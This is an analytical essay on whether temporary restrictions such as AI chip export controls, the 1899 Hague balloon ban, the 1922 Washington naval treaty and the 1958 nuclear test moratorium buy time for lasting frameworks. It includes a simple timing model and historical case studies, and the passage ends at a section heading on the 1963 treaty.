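# Temporary restrictions and lasting frameworks in strategic technology competition

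## Temporary restrictions, lasting frameworks and when delay helps

Strategic technology competition is rivalry between states over technologies that bear on military power. Over the past century it has centred on battleships, then nuclear weapons and supercomputers, and since 2022 on the specialised chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. States have often restricted a technology quickly and left the lasting rules for later. The powers that met at The Hague in 1899 banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years. In October 2022 the United States stopped sales of the most advanced AI chips to China through a Commerce Department rule, without a treaty.

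People who study these restrictions disagree about what they achieve. Supporters hold that a restriction delays the rival, giving the restricting state time to build up its industry, organise its allies or negotiate. Critics reply that the restriction relieves the pressure to do any of that work, while the rival learns to manage without the restricted goods. *Re-Balancing the Strategy of Tech Containment*, a Foreign Policy Research Institute essay, makes both arguments. It describes buying time as "the core of tech containment of China", with the time to be used to rebuild American chip production, bring Japan and the Netherlands into a common system of controls, and strengthen Taiwan's defences. But it also warns that controls "can shield the need for greater action at home", because lawmakers can keep adding restrictions in place of a fuller technology strategy.

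In 2025 the United States blocked exports to China of the software engineers use to design chips, then lifted the ban after a few weeks. The episode illustrates the claim that restrictions harden a rival. The ban caused almost no delay, but Beijing moved funding to Chinese software firms and its push for indigenisation, or making at home what it could no longer buy, stayed urgent after the ban ended, according to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, an April 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, counters that Chinese self-reliance is old Communist Party doctrine and predates the US chip controls. This does not rebut CSIS, which also treats the drive as old but argues that the controls sped it up and won over Chinese firms and agencies that had been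 less committed to it. The debate was still going in December 2026, when Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* contrasted the views of Anthropic and other advocates of tighter chip controls with those of Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

### Terms

A stopgap is a restriction used until something more lasting is ready. Some stopgaps have an expiry date, while others have none but are expected by their makers to erode. The 2025 software ban rested on "is informed" letters, in which the Commerce Department tells particular companies that a sale now needs a licence. CSIS classes these letters as narrow stop-gap notices. The broader chip controls have no end date, but they may also become less effective over time. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a fast-growing grey market have already undermined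 the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint.

A durable framework has a stated aim, a rule for changing its limits, a way to check compliance and the consent of those it depends on, so that it can outlast changes of technology and government. The usual example is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). According to Brown, Carlyle and colleagues' *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (2009), 188 states had ratified it, more than any other arms control agreement. Even this treaty began with a fixed term of 25 years. A conference under the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala led to its indefinite extension in 1995, according to 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons safety and security*. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that what the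 regime required included an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but that states did not have to rebuild it every few years.

An export control requires people to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad or to certain buyers. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on civilian goods and on "dual-use" goods, which also have military uses. Many controls apply only above a technical threshold, such as a certain level of computing performance for a chip. On 12 June 2026, BIS ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable AI models. As the policy analysts Graylin and Rosenwasser note, the United States had never before applied an export control to an AI model itself.

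Arms control means agreed limits between rivals on the number, type, testing or use of weapons. In the 1922 Washington treaty, for instance, five naval powers capped their battleship fleets. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) reproduces the definition most people use, which Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin published in 1961. It starts from the observation that military rivals also share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. Arms control therefore takes at least two parties, and the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* calls unilateral arms control "an oxymoron". In contrast, one government can impose an export control overnight without its rival's consent, which partly explains why export controls so often come first.

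A moratorium is a halt to an activity, declared by one party or agreed by several, usually without a full treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in this way in late 1958. The truce between the United States and China in autumn 2025 was similar but looser. Washington suspended a rule that extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies, and Beijing suspended parts of its new controls on rare earths, each for one year.

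A sunset clause ends a law or agreement on a set date unless it is renewed. The 1899 balloon ban, for example, had a five-year limit. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has explained fixed terms as a response to uncertainty about how an agreement will turn out, so an expiry date need not signal weak commitment.

Finally, verification is how one party checks that another is keeping to a limit. Under the NPT, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit civilian reactors. For AI, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes the option of a registry where owners record what chips they hold and where. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), US export controls on chips assume that someone can confirm who uses a chip after its sale, spot diversion through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting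 the same computing power, or "compute", through the cloud. The controls provide none of these abilities, which is enough to keep them from being a durable framework under the definition above.

### When delay makes the difference

A small model shows what has to be true for a delay to matter. Let T0 be the month in which a rival would reach some capability without the restriction, and T1 the month in which it gets there with the restriction in place. A framework takes P months to prepare, and work on it starts in month s, so it is ready in month s + P. The delay makes the difference only if

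T0 < s + P ≤ T1.

A framework that is ready by T0 would have been in time anyway. One that is ready after T1 misses even the postponed date.

The numbers in the table are invented. The rival reaches the capability in month 36 without the restriction and in month 54 with it, a delay of 18 months.

| Preparation time (P) | Start (s) | Framework ready (s + P) | In time without the restriction (month 36)? | In time with it (month 54)? |
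|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months | month 0 | month 40 | No | Yes |
| 40 months | month 20 | month 60 | No | No |
| 30 months | month 0 | month 30 | Yes | Yes |

Delay succeeds only in the top row. In the middle row the restriction held the rival back by the same 18 months, but nobody began the work until month 20, so the framework came six months late. In the bottom row the framework was ready six months before the rival's original date, so the delay was unnecessary. The inequality also gives the latest useful start, T1 − P, which is month 14 for a 40-month task. Without the restriction, the work would have had to begin four months before month 0.

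In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner describes a similar interval, the "adaptation buffer" between a dangerous AI capability's first appearance in leading models and its spread to everyone else. Toner gives two ways to lengthen it. Governments and companies can delay wide availability, which raises T1 in the model, or, without restricting anything, they can forecast the capability and start preparing earlier, which lowers s.

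Toner's case, which concerns terrorists and criminals, shows why T0 and T1 mean little without a specified capability. The cost of matching a fixed level of AI performance falls fast. A task that once took a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later, so chip controls hardly delay that capability. Toner considers them much more realistic as a way to limit who can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that may go into a leading cluster.

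Preparation cannot always start immediately, either. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, now argues for slowing AI development but thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the question then was "what would you do with the extra time?", since the models of the day were too weak to show the faults that safety researchers needed to study. If that is right, some preparation can start too early as well as too late, and a delay is wasted if it comes before that work can usefully begin.

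The model oversimplifies by treating a late framework as a failure. Five states had already tested nuclear weapons when the NPT opened for signature, and the treaty was still worth having. Rivals also negotiate limits on weapons that both already own. T0 and T1 are best read as the dates after which a given framework would be worth much less. For some frameworks, those dates differ from the date of the rival's first success.

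### How long a delay lasts

Delaying one input by a year seldom delays the capability by a year. Brown and colleagues modeled this problem for an imaginary country that is secretly building its first uranium bombs. They start from the stopgap argument that diplomacy may take months or years, and embargoes can slow the project in the meantime. In the model, an "interdictor" with limited resources chooses which tasks to delay, by embargo, sabotage or bombing, so as to postpone completion as long as possible. The proliferator observes this and re-plans to finish as early as possible. It can spend more to speed up some tasks, or switch among three methods of enriching uranium. T1 is the result after the proliferator has adjusted.

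In the paper's sample schedule, some tasks lie on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the length of the whole project, and a two-week delay to any one of them delays the project by two weeks. Another task lies off that path and has two weeks of slack, so a six-week delay to it delays the project by four. In the full case study, one step, "cascade loading", appears in all three enrichment methods and stayed a weak point however much effort the interdictor could spend. Restricting something that every route needs causes far more delay than restricting something with substitutes.

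Delays also shrink as technology matures. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined the history of the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, in twenty countries. Kemp concluded that nearly all states could now build a basic one without foreign help or any goods that export controls could catch. In the model's terms, T1 moves back towards T0. Kemp inferred that policy may have to shift from states' access to technology to their motives for wanting the bomb, which is a task for a lasting framework. Controls can also weaken from within. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom, the body through which Western governments coordinated their Cold War export controls, found that the regime's growth over time weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect.

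### When the restriction changes the preparation

So far P and s have stood still while the restriction moved T. In practice a restriction can move all of them.

A temporary restriction can shorten P by giving leverage. Haydn Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), treats the US chip controls as the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime and proposes to build a "Secure Chips Agreement" on them. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that an international agency had not found compliant with safeguards. Without the existing controls, members could not offer access to chips as a reward for joining. This leverage lasts only as long as the rival wants the chips.

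A restriction can also lengthen P. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests what the preparation months would involve: locating the world's AI chips, developing hardware that can report what a chip is doing, and setting up hotlines between governments. It also advises states to avoid steps that would make agreement harder, such as building covert data centres. A control that drives buyers to smugglers makes this preparation harder, because smuggled chips leave more hardware in places that a future inspector would have to discover. Smuggled chips also shorten the delay.

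The exchange of autumn 2025 offers mixed evidence on whether temporary restrictions help produce lasting frameworks. Two weeks after Washington extended its controls to subsidiaries, Beijing announced its own sweeping controls on rare earths, and soon afterwards the two governments agreed to the one-year suspensions. The controls brought the parties to a deal, but it covered little beyond the controls themselves, and CSIS expects the underlying disputes to flare up again. Its analysts add that allies who saw Washington trade away a security measure for economic concessions have reason to doubt the next such measure, which makes any joint framework slower to build.

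The start date can also slip because, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, a restriction in the United States may need only a single act by the executive, whereas making society more resilient takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies and private bodies. A government that finds it hard to build resilience will be tempted to stop at restrictions.

A restriction leaves the framework with more time to spare only if it delays the rival by more than the added preparation time and the delay in starting combined. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without a restriction work on the framework would start at once and take 34 months, finishing two months before the rival's date of month 36. The restriction moves that date to month 54. It also sours the talks, so that preparation takes 46 months, and eases the pressure, so that work starts in month 10. The framework is then ready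 in month 56, two months after the rival's new date, because the restriction delayed the rival by 18 months and the framework by 22.

### Four questions for each case

The model turns the general dispute into four questions that the history of a particular restriction can answer.

1. How long was the delay? This is the hardest to settle, because nobody observes the date on which the rival would have succeeded without the restriction. Nor have governments tried very hard to estimate it: The Foreign Service Journal (2025) observes that in 75 years of export controls their effectiveness "has seldom been rigorously evaluated".
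2. What work was the delay for, and did anyone do it? The work may be a treaty text, an inspection method, a new factory or a defence against the weapon. Where the restricting state never named any, the delay had no task to serve.
3. Was a successor ready when the restriction lapsed, wore out or fell to a change of government?
4. Did the restriction make a successor easier or harder to agree? Evidence for leverage would be a rival that accepted limits in order to have the restriction lifted. Evidence for the opposite would be broken-off talks, retaliation in kind, or a rival that no longer needed what the restriction withheld.

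## Bans with a time limit before nuclear weapons, 1899 to 1936

Governments agreed on two notable time-limited bans before nuclear weapons. The first, at The Hague in 1899, prohibited dropping explosives from balloons, a method that did not yet work. In the second, at Washington in 1922, the five main naval powers agreed to stop building battleships, the strongest weapon they had.

### The Hague balloon declaration

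Russia called the 1899 conference to discuss limits on armaments, and its programme included a permanent ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons. A sub-committee voted for the permanent ban, but in the full committee Captain William Crozier, an American delegate, moved to limit it to five years. The motion passed unanimously, according to Holls (1900), in *The Peace Conference at the Hague*. The Russian delegate, Colonel Gilinsky, had wanted at least ten years but gave way to make the vote unanimous.

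Crozier argued that the delegates had no experience of the weapons they were about to ban permanently. The case against balloons also depended on the state of the technology in 1899. A free balloon drifted with the wind, so its bombs might hit people who had no part in the fighting, without helping the attacker. A steerable airship would avoid this problem, and Crozier thought accurate bombing might even limit destruction to the points that mattered. Koremenos uses this kind of uncertainty to explain why agreements have fixed terms.

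Engineers were already close to a steerable craft. An aluminium airship had made headway against a strong wind in Germany in 1897 before it crashed, and Count Zeppelin was building his first. The US Army was paying the scientist Samuel Langley $50,000 to develop an aeroplane that could carry a man. In *Aerial Bombardment*, Royse (1928) suspects that such experiments did much to prompt Crozier's amendment. Russia's own airship projects had failed, and Royse thinks the Russians feared a weapon that only others could build.

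Holls, secretary of the American delegation, wrote that the conference acted "for humanitarian reasons alone". Royse found no humanitarian motive at all. The record mostly favours Royse, because the same delegates refused to limit powders, high explosives, field guns or muskets, all of which worked. But the Dutch general den Beer Poortugael seemed alarmed by "infernal machines which seem to fall from the sky", and foresaw balloons dropping gas on troops.

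All the states at the conference except Britain signed the ban, which ran from 4 September 1900 to 4 September 1905 (Dutch Treaty Database, *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*). It applied only in wars between parties and stopped applying if a non-party joined either side (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Declaration (IV,1)*). It had no inspection or enforcement mechanism (Cabinet, 2003).

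### The renewal of 1907 and the arrival of aircraft

By the time the ban expired, the Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont had steered an airship around the Eiffel Tower and the Wright brothers had flown an aeroplane. The French held bombing trials from airships in 1905. The second Hague conference did not meet until June 1907, so no rule was in force for almost two years.

Belgium proposed renewing the ban. *The Peace Convention*, a press report of August 1907 on Papers Past, records that 30 states voted in favour in committee, five voted against, including France and Russia, and nine abstained. Germany made its support conditional on unanimity, which France and Russia had already ruled out. The conference then adopted a British version that would last until the close of a third peace conference. The Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) counts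 27 of 44 states in favour. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not join. Among the great powers, only Britain and the United States ratified it, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*.

States' positions on the ban had shifted with their air strength. Russia had proposed the ban in 1899 but now had a growing airship programme and opposed it. Britain, the only state that had refused to sign in 1899, now led the campaign for renewal. It had the strongest navy and hardly any military aircraft, and airships could fly over its fleet. France, the leading air power, opposed renewal most consistently.

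The opponents preferred a rule about targets. The Hague regulations on land warfare already prohibited the bombardment of undefended towns, and France proposed adding the words "by any means whatsoever" to cover attack from the air. This rule had no expiry date, and progress in aviation could not make it obsolete. Its weakness was the word "undefended", since an attacker could find a garrison or a gun battery in almost any important city.

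On 1 November 1911 an Italian pilot, Giulio Gavotti, dropped four small bombs on Ottoman positions in Libya, the first bombing from an aeroplane. Italy had not signed the 1907 declaration. Germany began bombing cities in the first days of the First World War. The declaration did not apply to that war either, because neither Germany nor France was a party. In May 1942 the US War Department announced that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed".

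The third peace conference never met, so the declaration has never expired. The US Air Force lawyer Ted Richard, writing for the Lieber Institute in April 2026, recommended that the United States formally withdraw. He argued that Ukraine's use of satellite-guided triggers on balloons sent into Russia suggests the weapon may be useful after all.

The ban caused almost no delay, and this is the clearest answer to any of the four questions here. Russia and Japan, both parties to the ban, used only tethered observation balloons in their war of 1904–05. But Royse notes that a free balloon sent over enemy lines faced almost certain capture, and neither army had a steerable airship. The ban had also expired six years before Gavotti's flight.

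Governments also did not use the five years to prepare a rule for working aircraft. The 1899 conference had asked them to study limits on armed forces and military budgets, but in 1907 the US secretary of state, Elihu Root, told the American delegates there was reason to believe that they had not done so. The successor ban came two years late, and most of the powers that had aircraft did not join it. The first ban gave its supporters no leverage over these powers, because they had given up nothing they wanted back.

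A permanent ban might not have worked much better. The 1899 text let any party leave on a year's notice, so France could have withdrawn once its airships were ready. It would have had to withdraw openly rather than just decline to sign a renewal, but that seems a small obstacle for a government already testing bombs.

### The Washington treaty of 1922

Battleships and battlecruisers, together called capital ships, were the core of naval power in 1921, and the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning more. Japan had designed four ships of 47,500 tons with 18-inch guns, larger than any then afloat. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw an advantage in mutual limits because the Americans would have to shrink a fleet that Japan could not afford to match.

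The five powers agreed on these totals in the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922; The World and Japan Database). The capital-ship totals applied to replacement tonnage, so existing fleets could differ from them for a time.

| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
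| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. The powers also agreed to lay down no capital ships for ten years from 12 November 1921, with some exceptions. Britain could build two new ships, the United States could finish two under construction, and France and Italy could begin some replacements from 1927. Surplus ships had to be made unfit for combat within six months of the treaty taking effect. The US Navy sank one of its own, the unfinished battleship *Washington*, as a target in 1924. In the western Pacific, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to build no new bases or fortifications on specified islands.

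The treaty set out many more procedures than the balloon declaration. Each power had to tell the others when it laid down a replacement ship and what the ship's main dimensions were. The parties would meet after eight years to consider technical change, and any of them could request a conference earlier if its security worsened. Under the final articles, reproduced by ibiblio, the treaty would run to the end of 1936 and then continue until two years after a party gave notice. Unlike an agreement with a sunset clause, it would not expire automatically.

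The treaty had no inspectors, however. A battleship was hard to hide, but observers could not tell a ship's exact weight by looking at it, and Japan and Italy both built cruisers that exceeded the treaty's weight limit.

Royse argues that conferences restrict weapons only where the restriction suits military interests and, more narrowly, that no power has voluntarily curbed an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. The powers at Washington scrapped ships they valued, but Katō's reasoning fits the narrower claim well. Japan accepted a smaller fleet because it expected to do worse in an unrestricted race.

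### Why the competition moved to cruisers

The treaty defined future capital ships as warships, other than carriers, of more than 10,000 tons or with guns larger than 8 inches. It did not limit the number or total tonnage of warships below both thresholds. These included cruisers, the fast ships that scouted for the fleet and protected or raided merchant shipping.

The navies therefore had money and shipyards free to build cruisers, whose numbers were not limited. A cruiser much smaller than the 10,000-ton maximum also risked meeting a rival built to it, so 10,000 tons became the normal size. The first American "treaty cruiser", the *Pensacola*, was laid down in 1926 and carried ten 8-inch guns. To stay within the weight limit, its designers gave it side armour at most four inches thick, which was too thin to stop 8-inch shells.

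In 1927 President Calvin Coolidge invited the powers to Geneva to extend the limits to smaller ships. France and Italy declined. Britain wanted many small cruisers to guard its long trade routes, while the United States, which had few overseas bases, wanted larger ships with 8-inch guns and longer range. The conference ended after six weeks without an agreement.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited cruisers, eight years after the gap opened. It set separate limits by gun size, allowing the United States 180,000 tons of cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches, Britain 146,800 and Japan 108,400. France and Italy did not accept the cruiser limits. The parties also agreed not to lay down replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, although France and Italy could still build some tonnage they had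 not yet used.

Competition then moved into the lighter class. Japan and the United States built large cruisers with fifteen guns of about 6 inches, and Japan later replaced those on its *Mogami* class with 8-inch guns. Competition again shifted to what remained unrestricted with multiple-warhead missiles in the 1970s and redesigned AI chips after 2022.

### Japan's withdrawal and the end of the naval limits

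The London treaty divided the Japanese navy, whose planners wanted heavy-cruiser tonnage equal to 70 per cent of the American figure and got 60. Officers who supported the treaties, known as the Treaty Faction, argued that a race with the much richer United States would leave Japan worse off. Their opponents, the Fleet Faction, saw the ratios as a danger and a humiliation. By 1934 the Fleet Faction had forced leading members of the Treaty Faction out of the service. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which ended the treaty two years later. Japan demanded equal limits at a last conference in London and walked out in January 1936.

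Britain, France and the United States signed a successor treaty in March 1936. It kept the 35,000-ton limit and reduced the largest gun to 14 inches. According to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, the gun limit would return to 16 inches if any Washington power had not accepted the lower limit by April 1937. Japan did not accept it. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the old limits expired. That November, Japan began building the *Yamato*, with guns of just over 18 inches.

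### What the naval halt achieved

The delay is unusually easy to estimate because the cancelled ships had already been designed. Japan gave up 18-inch guns in 1922 and laid down a ship to carry them in 1937, about fifteen years later. That is probably an upper limit, because the navy took roughly a third of the Japanese government's spending in 1921 and Japan might have had to cancel some of the ships anyway. Still, from the signing of the treaty in February 1922 to its expiry at the end of 1936, the three largest navies together began only two new capital ships, both British and both permitted by the treaty.

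Historians generally credit the treaty with saving all three governments a great deal of money and calming relations in the Pacific for about a decade. The cruiser race used up part of the savings. Few people expected the treaty to also give the American and Japanese navies experience with carriers, the type of ship that would replace the battleship. It let each power convert two unfinished capital ships into carriers, including the American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and the Japanese *Akagi* and *Kaga* (Naval Gazing, 2018).

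The British historian Correlli Barnett blamed the treaty for ending Britain's naval supremacy and weakening the industry behind it. Without battleship orders, shipyards and armour makers that Britain would need again in the late 1930s closed or lost skilled workers. The counterargument is that Britain was deeply in debt after the First World War and would have struggled to win a building race against the United States. The treaty may have secured a parity with the United States that Britain could not have kept by building ships.

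American critics argue that the freeze on fortifying Pacific bases left the Philippines and Guam weak when Japan attacked in 1941. But Congress had shown little interest in paying for such bases before 1922, and the freeze ended with the treaty, five years before the attack. The naval historian John Kuehn adds that the lack of bases pushed the US Navy to develop ships and support methods for long-distance operations, which later helped it fight across the Pacific.

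A third complaint is that restrictions relieve the pressure on governments to use the time to prepare. Consistent with this, the United States did not even build up to its treaty limits in the 1920s, and Congress authorised a fleet of that size only in 1934. The treaty may not have caused this neglect, though, since voters and legislators after the war wanted lower military spending anyway.

The parties used the halt to negotiate cruiser limits, and they had a successor treaty text ready nine months before the old limits expired, but Japan did not consent to it. The Washington treaty had made the 1930 agreement easier by giving the powers a common way to measure ships and a set of ratios to start from. By 1936 those ratios were the obstacle to Japan's consent. Japan had accepted them when its leaders feared an American building programme, but after more than a decade in which Congress funded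 little construction, its navy no longer saw enough reason to accept an inferior share.

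## Halting nuclear tests: the moratoria of 1958 and 1992

The nuclear powers have stopped testing their weapons twice, both times without a treaty in force that required it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped in late 1958 and did not resume for 34 months. The second halt spread from country to country between 1990 and 1996. In late 2026 it still held among the five oldest nuclear powers, although there were disputed allegations of very small explosions.

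Observers in the 1920s could see a battleship in its dock. A nuclear test in the open air is also hard to hide, because its radioactive debris drifts around the world. But a deep underground test can trap the debris, leaving only seismic waves that resemble those of an earthquake. Most of the technical argument between 1958 and 1963 was about how to distinguish underground tests from earthquakes.

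### The Geneva experts and their network

Fallout made nuclear testing a public issue. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. The Soviet Union wanted to stop testing first and arrange monitoring afterwards, while the United States wanted monitoring settled before it signed anything. On 31 March 1958, days after finishing a large test series, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the others did. President Eisenhower dismissed the offer as a "gimmick" but proposed that scientists study whether monitoring could work. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the two governments never agreed on the purpose of this study. The Soviet Union saw it as a formality before a treaty, while the United States saw it as a way to find out whether a treaty was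 feasible.

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The delegates soon agreed that they could detect tests in the air and the sea. But they had data from only one underground test, the American Rainier shot of September 1957, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT).

Their method relied on "first motion", the direction in which the ground first moves when a seismic wave arrives. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first wave, the P-wave, should lift the ground at every station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and the ground should drop first at some stations. Several stations must record this first movement clearly above the background noise, so detecting smaller explosions requires a denser network. The delegations proposed networks of widely different sizes.

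| Proposal | Control posts | Expected performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | Existing earthquake stations would be enough |
| American study | About 650 | Identify 90% of events of 1 kiloton or more |
| British, by William Penney | 160 to 170 | Identify 90% of events of 5 kilotons or more |

Both sides recommended a system based on Penney's. It would leave between 20 (the Soviet estimate) and 100 (the American estimate) events a year that only a site visit could explain. The Western delegates wanted an inspection after every such event. The Soviet delegates wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. The conference ended without resolving this disagreement.

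The next day Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for one year from the start of treaty talks on 31 October. All three governments rushed through extensive test series in the remaining two months, and the Soviet Union conducted two more tests in early November before it stopped. The American pledge expired at the end of 1959. Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first, and the halt continued on that informal basis.

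### Explosions and earthquakes

Data from Hardtack II, one of the last American test series, contradicted the experts' estimates within weeks. In January 1959 the chief US delegate told the Soviet side that the Geneva network would reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, not 5 as the experts had estimated. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like 5-kiloton explosions, but by the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number was about zero.

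One source of this error was the conversion from the size of a seismic signal to the size of the bomb. Seismologists measure the signal by its magnitude, m, on a logarithmic scale. Romney related it to the yield Y, in kilotons, by

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y.

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. Under the formula magnitude = 3.9 + (2/3) log₁₀(yield in kilotons), that limit corresponds to about 19 kilotons. Later measurements at the main test sites gave much lower yields for the same magnitude.

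| Relation | Where it applies | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y | Romney's formula of about 1960 | About 19 kilotons |
| m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | Nevada, in soft volcanic rock (published 1981) | About 10 kilotons |
| m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | Main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan (published 1992) | 2.5 kilotons |

The Soviet Union accepted the 4.75 threshold in March 1960, on condition that all three states also refrain from smaller tests. The proposed ban was therefore far stricter than American officials believed, especially for the Soviet Union.

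Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, calculated that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity would barely strain the surrounding rock. This effect, called decoupling, might make the signal up to 300 times weaker. Small TNT explosions in cavities supported the principle, though they reduced the signal by less. Soviet delegates were outraged that a government that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it.

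Decoupling also proved hard to carry out. In September 1962 American engineers planned a cavity for a shot of only 100 tons, expecting the work to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun to dig the cavity.

### What researchers did during the halt

James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, responded to the Hardtack data by appointing the Panel on Seismic Improvement, led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner. At its first meeting, in January 1959, the panel looked for ways to strengthen the Geneva network without adding manned posts. It suggested placing 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10, adding unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart, and lowering instruments into boreholes thousands of feet deep.

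The panel also suggested studying surface waves, which travel along the ground instead of through the earth's interior. It estimated that these alone could identify at least a quarter of the earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. Surface waves turned out to be the best lead. By 1963 researchers had compared earthquakes and explosions that sent equally strong short-period waves through the earth's crust. Most of the earthquakes produced surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from an explosion. First motion, which the negotiators had relied on, proved very unreliable because background noise often hid it.

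Before 1960 the US government spent about $0.7 million a year on basic seismology. The Berkner panel outlined a budget of about $18 million a year, and Congress provided roughly that much. The Defense Department started the research programme, Vela, on 2 September 1959, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). One of its projects set up about 125 standard seismic stations around the world. Their records later helped geologists establish that the earth's crust consists of moving plates.

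The halt hindered this work. The panel wanted the United States to resume underground nuclear explosions "as soon as feasible" to study the chances of cheating, according to the N.Z. Press Association's June 1959 news report *Underground A-Tests*. Vela's plans included small nuclear shots, but Soviet negotiators feared that the United States would use them to develop weapons. The fear had some basis, since the Pentagon planned to attach weapons experiments to the shots. The two sides could not agree on safeguards, and until testing resumed, seismologists had to work with data from a handful of nuclear explosions.

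Research on the politics and strategy of arms control also grew quickly. In autumn 1960 *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, published a special issue, *Arms Control*. Its editor, Gerald Holton, wrote that nobody could have assembled papers of that range and quality a year earlier. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who led the project's editorial board, blamed the thin literature on "the lack of anything to publish, not secrecy restrictions". The contributors ranged from Edward Teller, the best-known scientific opponent of a test ban, to Senator Hubert Humphrey, who wrote about how the government should organise itself for arms control.

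Many of the same people met that summer for a study in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Arms Control Wonk's *Endless Summer* (2012) lists Wiesner, the physicist Hans Bethe, the economist Thomas Schelling and the young political scientist Morton Halperin among the participants. Schelling and Halperin drew on the discussions for *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which gave the field its standard definition. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), Halperin had pestered Schelling for a short general book to replace scattered essays. Schelling and Halperin argued that arms control and military strategy should have largely the same aims, and they counted unilateral and unspoken restraint as arms control, which would include the informal test halt.

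These ideas soon reached the government. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Arms Control, Disarmament and National Security* records that President Kennedy called the *Daedalus* issue the "Bible" on the subject. Kennedy also made Wiesner his science adviser. In September 1961, after the testing halt had ended, Kennedy's administration gained a permanent Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to do work that temporary panels had done until then.

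### The Soviet resumption

On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began its largest test series yet. It cited the Berlin crisis and the nuclear tests of France, which had exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and had never joined the halt. But a series of that size must have taken a long time to prepare. By the end of the year the Soviet Union had conducted nearly 60 tests, including one of a bomb of about 50 megatons, still the largest ever exploded.

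The United States was not ready to resume testing. Its weapons laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, because a purchase might have suggested that Washington was about to break the halt. They managed a small underground test on 15 September but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962. By the usual count, the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, more than in any other year. Some of these were probably tests postponed during the halt.

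Early in 1962 a panel under Bethe studied the Soviet test series. It found that Soviet warheads had become much more powerful for their weight, and concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research during the halt. The moratorium had stopped explosions but not design work, so it delayed Soviet weapons by less than its 34 months. It also put the United States, which had not prepared to resume testing, at a disadvantage, and this made American officials warier of informal halts.

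### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

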